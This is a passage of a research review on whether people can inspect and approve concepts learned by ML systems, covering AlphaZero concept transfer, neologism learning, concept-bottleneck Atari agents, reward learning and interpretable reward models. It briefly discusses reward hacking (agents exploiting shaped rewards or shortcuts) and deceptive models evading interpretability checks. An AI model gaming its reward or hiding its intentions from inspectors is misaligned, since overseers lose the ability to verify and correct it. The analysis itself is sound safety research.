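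A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a feature that split the workers three to two looks the same as one on which they all agreed. Singla and Feizi did measure agreement on a different question, whether a spurious feature means the same thing across images. For each spurious feature, they collected the 65 training images of the object that activated it most and showed five new workers the top and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups. This is good evidence that a feature's meaning holds steady across those 65 images, but they were only the top 5% for that object. The check also did not test whether "spurious" was the right label, and it left out the 1,000 core features, which would include any shortcut that the workers missed.

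Singla and Feizi first used the labels to test other networks. They added noise to the regions that a feature highlighted and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6. So for drakes, the workers had identified something that mattered to a network they had never seen. But the effect varied by class, and noise over a spurious feature reduced accuracy by 46 points for woks but by only 1.5 points for bullet trains.

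The gate covered only five of the 2,048 features in that layer for each object. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so checking further down the list would probably have found more. Heatmaps also can't show a signal that has no particular location, such as a person's gender.

Later work extended the labels and used them in training. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) covers 5,000 pairs of object and feature, 630 of them spurious, and uses them to measure bias in 89 networks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) trains networks to rely on the core regions, partly by adding noise everywhere else. A combination of two such methods raised accuracy based on core features by 11.84% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. People's judgements of learned features thus shaped what networks were trained to do. But the same labels determined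 which regions counted as core in the test, so a shortcut that workers had wrongly approved could have improved the score.

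## Teaching people concepts that a machine learned first

Singla and Feizi's workers only had to recognise familiar things, such as a duck's head or a patch of water. A model may also learn concepts that people have no word for. These are the alien concepts that worried Sotala, and an inspector has no name to check them against. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who earlier led the work on TCAV, thinks people should learn some of these concepts from the machines.

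### The case for a shared vocabulary

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) discusses the Korean word "jeong", which means an affection that is weaker than love, never romantic and slow to grow. To help a foreigner understand it, a Korean has to explain a good deal about Korean culture. Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two circles that overlap only partly. If the circles coincided, aligning a machine with human values would be easier, because people and machines could express the same values. Kim expects surprising behaviour to come from the machine concepts that people don't share, and argues that saliency maps failed because researchers, Kim included, had pretended that these concepts did not exist.

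*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for what machines have learned. Its example is a neuron that its discoverers called the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet found. Users could also combine a new word with ordinary ones, for example to ask for an answer that is short but good in the machine's sense.

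One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, much as Wentworth hopes. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines that outperform people must have learned things that people haven't, so the gap will probably widen. This reply is more convincing about skills than about goals, since a program can find better moves than any person and still have the same concept of checkmate. Hewitt and colleagues accept a second objection, that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but think long descriptions are too cumbersome for regular use. That hardly matters for a single inspection, but a short word would be more useful to people who had to discuss the same concept every week.

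### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is convenient for testing whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because programs play far better than people and researchers can set puzzles to measure what a player has learned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network still encodes many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) looks for concepts that human players lack.

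They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activity, as TCAV does. TCAV needs a person to supply examples of the concept, which nobody could do here, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the network's activity z after each move of the preferred line (+) and of some inferior lines (−). They then looked for a v with few non-zero entries for which

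v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

If AlphaZero chose the line because it increased something, such as the activity of its pieces, v should point towards that increase. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. As an invented example, suppose two units have activations (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the inferior one. Then v = (1, 0) meets the condition, because 3 is more than 1, and v = (0, 1) does not.

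This method produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that apply to a single position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
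- **Is it new to people?** The researchers tried to reconstruct v from patterns of activity found in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns found in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Together, the filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The second filter provides only indirect evidence of novelty, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

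Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
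|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5 to provoke Black into driving it away with a pawn, then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The player solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the player seems to have learned to use something that neither player nor researchers could easily define.

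Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from these results gives at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 times its standard error rather than seven, which is still reasonable evidence that scores improved.

The study is weaker evidence about why the grandmasters improved. The researchers compared each player's score only with that player's earlier score. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although they had included that comparison for the student networks. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard are less susceptible to it. They call the study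 a proof of concept. The puzzles also test calculation, because a player can know an idea and still miss the one move that makes it work.

Experiments with control groups have given mixed results for other kinds of machine-learned knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the idea of such tests to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 used "ultra-strong" for machine learning that produces hypotheses people can learn to apply. In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues found that people who could not reliably infer a concept from examples could apply a definition a program had learned. Unlike a network such as AlphaZero's, that program expressed its results as logical rules. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models explained strategies another program had learned for problems such as finding a blockage in a water system with as few measurements as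 possible. People who read the explanations did no better at choosing informative tests than people who taught themselves.

### Asking a model what a new word means

AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters its moves, but a language model can also describe a concept in words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions are accurate. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaved exactly as before on prompts without it.

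To teach the concept "single-sentence answer", the researchers added a request containing the new word to 700 questions and paired each question with a single-sentence answer. Training adjusted the word's embedding until the word made such answers likely and the model's usual long answers less likely. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. Finally, in a step they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

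When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its response falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as one synonym. They thought this was a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has a similar effect on the model.

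For longer descriptions, the researchers put 12 questions about each new word to Gemma and had Gemini condense the replies into one instruction. They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training answers:

(score with the prompt − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65% of the gap. The results for seven concepts were as follows:

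| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves. But a misleading description got the highest score in the table. The training answers for "wrong answers" were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, while the description called for random words or strings of characters, unhelpfulness and spelling mistakes. It scored well because gibberish is also a wrong answer, but an inspector who read it would expect nonsense rather than plausible falsehoods.

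Some of the synonyms may be left over from the method, because each new word began with the embedding of an existing one. The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". An inspector could easily mistake these leftovers for part of the concept. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the project, adds that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

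All seven concepts also have ordinary English names, so the researchers could tell that the description of "wrong answers" was misleading. They did train one word for a property with no everyday name, producing answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. The word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a prompt with five examples instead. So a word can control a concept that people would struggle to describe, but the plug-in scores don't show whether the model could describe it to them.

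### Testing the person and testing the description

The chess puzzles and plug-in evaluation are both better tests than asking people whether an explanation convinces them, because a convincing explanation can fail either one. The puzzles test whether a person can anticipate the machine's choices, while plug-in evaluation tests how a description affects a model and needs no human reader. "Lack" did well in plug-in evaluation, but a person told that the concept was "lack" would be unlikely to predict shorter recipes.

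An inspection gate could combine the two. A model would describe the concept, developers would check that the description reproduced the behaviour, and people who had read only the description would predict how the model would respond to new prompts. The trial would need a control group who saw examples without the description, and some prompts should come from outside the training data. A description like the one for "wrong answers" would probably fail at the prediction stage.

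A few successful predictions would still be weak evidence. Each grandmaster had about four test puzzles per concept, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, even four correct answers out of four would be compatible with an error rate as high as 53%. The researchers also picked positions that illustrated the concept, so the puzzles covered its clearest cases, as top examples do.

### Is a concept safe to pursue once people can use it?

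A grandmaster who learns when AlphaZero sacrifices its queen has learned something useful for winning. AlphaZero also plays to win, so its search rejects the sacrifice where it would lose. An agent rewarded for the sacrifice itself would give up its queen even when that loses the game. The grandmaster's understanding would be equally accurate in both cases, because it covers what the concept is and when AlphaZero uses it. To approve the concept as an objective, people would also have to judge what would happen if an agent pursued it for its own sake.

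Scoring people by how often they match the machine's choices can make that judgement harder. In the chess study, a player who understood AlphaZero's idea but had a good reason to prefer another move would have lost a point. This is sensible when the machine is the better player and winning is the goal for both. If the concept is "good answer", an inspector must be able to predict which answers the machine will favour and still disagree with it. Training people until they agree with the machine would remove the independent judgement that the gate depends on.

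Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Gemma a new word for answers that Gemma itself scores highly. Gemma scored several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then asked for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", and Gemma scored the results at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. For a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good" answer was effusive, while the "extremely not good" one was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. If developers planned to use Gemma's scores as a reward, inspectors could use such a word to see quickly what the reward favoured. They would still have to decide whether they wanted effusive answers, and a few samples would not show what strong optimisation of the scores would produce.

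Teaching also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, favour long conversations in which a model works out what a person has misunderstood and adapts its explanations. They concede that this suits cooperative models better than potentially deceptive ones, and that methods which examine a model's internal activity may be more appropriate when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by changing parts of the model during the conversation and checking its explanations against the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers had collected themselves.

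After Kim's 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that the concepts people had not yet learned might include some that were very important for safety, and asked why Kim did not try to restrict what machines know instead. Kim answered that people will never share all of a machine's concepts and may be unable to understand some of them, so researchers should choose carefully which to learn. A gate could apply the questioner's idea more narrowly, by letting a model keep a concept that no inspector had managed to learn but barring developers from using it in an objective. This would work for concepts that developers add deliberately, but it would not stop a reward model from picking up an unlearned concept unnoticed from its training data.

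## Game-playing agents and robots that show their concepts or rewards for approval

One way to keep unapproved concepts out of an agent is to build it so that it can use only concepts that people have named. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for nine Atari games. Their agents, which they call SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), choose each move in three stages:

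- **Objects.** An extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, such as "ball" and "player", with properties such as position, size and colour.
- **Relations.** Formulas that people wrote in advance turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
- **Action.** A small neural network learns to choose moves from the relations. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of questions such as "Is the left flag more than 15 pixels away?", and the tree plays the game.

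Because the tree makes the decisions, the path it follows for a given screen is a faithful explanation of the move. The researchers made the first stage easy by reading the objects from the game's memory, a method that is almost free of errors. They then simulated a worse extractor, which missed 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. With the worse extractor, versions that kept the neural network learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

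### The fault in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one screen, they found that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. They then noticed that the game's program makes the enemy follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent that copies the enemy plays well.

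To test this reading, they made the enemy invisible but left it playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, as did the scores of conventional deep-learning agents, whose saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps had made it look as if these agents had a sensible strategy when they did not, as with the tunnel in Breakout.

Nobody had planted this fault or told the inspectors to look for it, so its discovery is some evidence that people who can read an agent's rules can find a shortcut they had not been warned about. But it is a single fault, and the people who found it had built the system. They did not test whether anyone else would notice it, or count the faults they missed.

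The repair was simple. The researchers deleted the enemy from the list of objects and trained the agent again, and the new agent could play whether or not the enemy was visible. They acted as the "expert" in the other games too, removing concepts that they considered unimportant and sometimes adding rewards. These are some of the average scores over three training runs:

| Game | Before guidance | After guidance | Random play | Human |
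|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

The Pong score hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at scores would have noticed neither the fault nor the repair. In Boxing, the score fell by more than a quarter. The researchers had removed concepts including past positions and speeds, which the agent may have needed. Removing concepts also cut average training time from about 12.5 hours to 7.6.

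### Rewarding a concept that everyone can read

The expert can also put a concept into the objective. Delfosse and colleagues add up the relations g that the agent computes, each with a weight α that the expert chooses:

R_expert = Σ α_g · g.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided agents did not complete the level but scored nearly as well as a person. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

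Skiing was harder. The game gives a large bonus for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end of the run, so it is hard for the agent to learn which actions earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the average score rose to about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

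An inspector would have had no reason to reject the first version as mislabelled, because "horizontal distance from the flag" was exactly what the formula computed. The mistake was that the agent could earn the reward through behaviour the researchers didn't intend. They found this by watching the trained agent. That is easy in an Atari game, but Byrnes expects this kind of trial and error to fail with agents capable of hiding their intentions.

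### A tester who passes or rejects the reward

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) propose a method in which an agent learns a reward function from data and explains it to a human tester, who passes or rejects the explanation.

The main example is a self-driving car. In its data, drivers stop for people walking dogs, but dogs never cross the road alone, so several rewards fit the data equally well. The table gives these rewards invented weights. The reward for stopping is the sum of the weights that apply to the scene, so when a person crosses with dogs, the first three weights are added together.

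| The car should stop for | Person | Dog | Person and dog together | Other object | Reward: person with dogs | Reward: dogs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, ignoring dogs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only people with dogs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| People or dogs | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Anything, even a plastic bag | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The designers want the car to stop for people or dogs. Suppose it has learned to stop only for people with dogs. The procedure then runs as follows:

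1. The tester picks a familiar scene, a person crossing with dogs, and asks the car to explain its reward there.
2. The car reports a reward of 10 and the weight of each feature. The weight for "dog" is 0.
3. The tester rejects the explanation, because dogs ought to matter.
4. The car offers the explanation of another reward that fits the data, "people or dogs", and the tester ranks it above the first.
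5. The algorithm discards every reward whose explanation is closer to the rejected one than to the preferred one. It then picks the most probable remaining reward and returns to step 1, until an explanation passes in every test scene.

The weight of 0 in a familiar scene reveals the problem, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog alone in the road. This is an advantage over asking people to list everything the data might have left out. But with these numbers, a single ranking rules out only the reward for people with dogs. It doesn't rule out the reward that ignores dogs, though that reward's weight of 0 for "dog" should fail the next check. Nor does it rule out the reward for stopping for anything. A tester who looks only at the weight for "dog" will approve that reward, and the car will then brake for plastic bags.

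For rewards that are weighted sums like these, Mahmud and colleagues prove that each ranking halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven rankings would remove about 99% of them. The proof assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. They also prove that one perfect explanation from the tester would be enough to identify the reward, but giving one would require the tester to write down every correct weight, which amounts to writing the reward by hand.

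They tried the method on five small simulated tasks. Two involved stopping for people and dogs and choosing safe roads. In the others, the agent had to avoid water, avoid lava that was absent from the training data, or collect coins whose colours changed after training. The tester ranked 64 pairs of explanations for the simpler rewards and 256 pairs for those that used a neural network. The paper reports no human participants, and the researchers evidently simulated the tester, since they repeated everything with 60 random seeds and new data each time. The average rewards were as follows:

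| Task | No explanations | Ranked gradients | Ranked saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −6.33 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| People and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

More data of the same kind did not have this effect. Accuracy on new situations stopped improving after 128 examples for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the others.

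With people and dogs, the agent did far worse when saliency maps were checked than when nothing was checked. The maps in this study showed each weight's size but not its sign, so a reward for stopping for dogs looked the same as a penalty for doing so. Even a faultless tester could not have told them apart, and a gate that relied on such maps could let through the opposite of what people wanted.

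The results with gradients measure how much a tester who never makes mistakes would help. Real testers might find short lists of named features easier to judge than heatmaps, but this study did not test that. The method's task is also easier when the reward is a weighted sum, because the weights are the same in every scene. With a neural network, an explanation that is sound in a familiar scene may not hold in a new one.

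### Adding a concept after a correction

Mahmud and colleagues' agents started with all the features that might matter. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a robot add a feature that its designers had left out. For example, a person pushes a robot arm aside as it carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. If the robot's features include only the height above the table and the angle of the cup, no weighting of them explains the push.

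The robot detects this by estimating how well the correction fits any reward it can express. It assumes that people choose a path τ with a probability proportional to

exp(β · R(τ)),

where R is the path's reward and β measures how closely people's choices follow the reward. If the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature and asks the person to teach it one.

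The person does this with "feature traces", which show how a single feature changes, whereas ordinary demonstrations show the whole task. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the arm above the laptop and moves it away, so that closeness falls steadily along the path. For any two positions in the trace, the earlier one is therefore closer to the laptop. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in one set of experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 of these comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network on them to calculate the feature.

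The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the original push then sets its weight:

new weight = old weight − α · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned),

where Φ is the feature's total along a path and α is the size of the adjustment. In an invented example, closeness to the laptop totals 12 along the planned path and 4 along the corrected one. If α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.8. The features in this formula count as costs, so the robot will now keep away from the laptop.

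After the robot trains the network to represent the feature, it adds the network's output to the reward without a human check, then plans a new path. The person chooses what to teach but does not get to see what the robot learned, which can differ from what the person intended. The full description of the arm's state contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and Bobu and colleagues found that the network often picked up spurious correlations among them. They therefore cut the list to 36 and, in their main tests, used only positions or only orientations.

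In their user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a cursor to move a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real one. After a practice task, each person gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. The features they taught had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between users and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

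Participants saw pictures of the three learned features only after teaching them all. They generally thought the robot had learned the right thing, and the pictures strengthened their belief that they had taught it well. Those who had done better than average on all three features were more certain of success even before seeing the pictures, which suggests that confidence was somewhat related to how well they had done. But nobody asked participants to accept or reject a feature, and none saw a deliberately faulty one. They were also told which features to teach, whereas a real user would first have to work out what was missing.

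A poor feature can undo the benefit. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), an extended version of the work, compares Bobu and colleagues' method with one that learns the whole reward from experts' demonstrations. Adding one user-taught feature to the robot's existing ones gave better rewards than learning from demonstrations, but building the reward entirely from user-taught features gave no reliable advantage. The researchers conclude that future work must find ways for the robot to decide whether to accept a new feature. They suggest, among other options, showing the person the feature, or examples of the behaviour it leads to, and letting the person decide.

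Some later work reduces the human role instead. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a system in which language models identify a missing feature and define it without human input. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is uncertain about before people give demonstrations. The researchers compared this robot with one that acted out its current plan and one that gave no guidance. Naming the feature may help people teach it, but they still have no chance to check what the robot learned.

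### Concepts that carry more than their names

All of these checks assume that a named concept carries only the information in its name. Information leakage, also called concept leakage, often breaks this assumption in models with a concept bottleneck. Suppose a model must identify birds using named concepts such as "black wings", and it scores crows 0.91 and ravens 0.97 on that concept. An inspector correctly reads both scores as "yes", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

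Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the true label for a concept, Ĉ the model's version of that concept, and Y the final answer. The model leaks information about the answer if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

The other form replaces Y with a different concept in the same inequality. For example, the score for "black wings" might also carry information about beak shape.

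The Pong agent had no leakage in this sense. Its record of the enemy's height carried a lot of information about the ball's height, but so did the enemy's real height. The agent would therefore have passed a leakage test, even though the label "enemy height" hid that it was using the enemy's height to track the ball.

Accuracy tests do not detect leakage, because a model can predict a concept correctly every time while its scores also carry other information. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), a 2021 study found significant leakage when a model learned its concepts and its task together, even if the researchers had explicitly removed correlations between the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage more directly by training one simple classifier on the true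 concept labels and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second predicts the answer better, the scores must contain information that the labels do not.

Proposed remedies either remove the extra information or carry it outside the named concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses "hard" bottlenecks, which round every score to yes or no, so that 0.91 and 0.97 both become yes. Other designs add unnamed concepts to absorb the extra information, or let the model use the image directly as well as the concepts. These designs may keep the named concepts cleaner, but by design they also let the model base decisions on information that inspectors can't read.

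Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. One experiment used photographs of birds and only 22 named concepts. A model that learned to identify species from the true concept labels was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 additional unnamed units. The two models scored 93.9 and 93.7 out of 100 at recognising the named concepts, so someone checking only those concepts would have learned almost nothing about the difference in species accuracy.

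The researchers also trained the larger model to give the right answer when they set all the named concepts to their true values. This made it more likely to keep using those concepts, and correcting them improved its answers. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two separately trained copies of the smaller model did. Without the extra training goal, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such leakage can be "benign" and that a partial explanation is still useful.

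This is a good argument for models that help people identify birds, but a weaker one for an inspection gate. Inspectors can learn little about the combined effect of 500 smaller weights from the five largest, and the gain of almost 26 percentage points suggests the effect was large. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts and may make corrections less reliable when conditions change, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to rebut either concern. Both concerns matter more if the bottleneck is part of a reward, as in some reward models for language, because an agent will then pursue the unnamed information along with the named concepts. Inspectors could estimate how much the unnamed information affects the reward by holding the named concepts fixed and measuring how much the reward still varies.

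## Audits of reward models and of a language model with a hidden objective

Reward models are an obvious place for an inspection gate, because a language model trained on their scores is optimised for whatever concepts they have learned. Most reward models, however, output only a number, so an inspector can see that one answer scored 7.1 and another 5.8, but not why. Some researchers have therefore built reward models from parts that people can understand, while others have tried to analyse the internals of ordinary ones.

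### Reward models with readable parts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten named concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The model gives answer y to prompt x a score cₖ on each concept, and sets a weight wₖ for each concept from the prompt alone. The reward is

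r(x, y) = w₁(x) · c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) · c₁₀(x, y).

The model then converts the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

Because the weights depend on the prompt, an inspector has no single list of weights to approve. The model might reward verbosity in stories and penalise it in factual answers. That could be what people want, but someone who had checked only the stories wouldn't know about the penalty.

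For "readability" to mean readability, somebody has to say which of two answers is more readable, and ten concepts require ten such labels for every pair of answers. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the system choose which labels to request. Their best method, expected information gain, considers many versions of the model that are plausible given the labels so far. The value of a new label is

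H(average prediction) − average H(prediction),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the versions give a 90% chance that the first answer is the more honest one, and the other half give 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version has an uncertainty of only 0.47, so the label is worth about 0.53 bits. If every version says 50%, the label is worth nothing and the system doesn't ask. The system in the tank fable wasted its questions on borderline cases. This method looks for cases where definite rival concepts disagree.

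This method of choosing labels improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random selection did, but every method predicted preferences about equally well. A developer who tracked only preference accuracy could not tell how closely the "honesty" score tracked honesty. The labels also came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the results show how well the scores matched the way GPT-4o uses these words, rather than the way people do. "Helpfulness" is also nearly as broad as "good answer", so its score could easily rely on a shortcut.

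Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, don't choose the concepts in advance. Their design, SARM, attaches an SAE to the middle layer of a language model and discards the later layers. The reward is

r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the end of the answer and wᵢ is its weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. GPT-4o describes each feature after reading passages that activate it. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, compared with 72.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Readable parts therefore need not make a reward model less accurate.

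The descriptions may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues did not test them on people, and some of the published examples fit badly. GPT-4o described feature 60427, which raises the score, as consistently related to communication, privacy and ethics, but one of its three examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature responds partly to such lines, a language model could earn reward by adding one to every answer, and an inspector who trusted the description would have approved the feature as "ethical considerations". Another feature, which lowers the score, is supposedly for derogatory, offensive or illegal content, but one of its examples is a mild joke about nationalities in a bar.

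Zhang and colleagues showed that they could control the reward through a feature. When they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere. But they had chosen this feature by comparing its activity on preferred and rejected answers, so the experiment supports that way of choosing features rather than GPT-4o's descriptions of them. When they replaced the trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the reward model still scored 68.4, above GPT-4o's 64.9. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model's features match their labels.

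### Credit for a score and control over it

For ordinary reward models, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, offers a software library that divides a score among the network's components. The last step of such a model, the reward head, computes

r = w · h + b,

where h is the network's final activity, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Each of the network's 32 layers has two components: attention, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total, so

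h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂,

where h₀ comes from the input, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer l. Multiplying each term by w gives each component's credit, and the credits add up to the score, apart from the constant b.

Nadaf then tested whether the components with the most credit also had the most effect on the score. The test takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, replaces one component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and records the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between credit and effect across the 64 components, which would be 1 if the two rankings agreed and 0 if they were unrelated.

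| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Credit did not predict effect in either of these production reward models. On Skywork's helpfulness example, the last MLP had the most credit (5.60), but replacing its output had almost no effect on the score, while replacing the first MLP's output changed it by 30.31.

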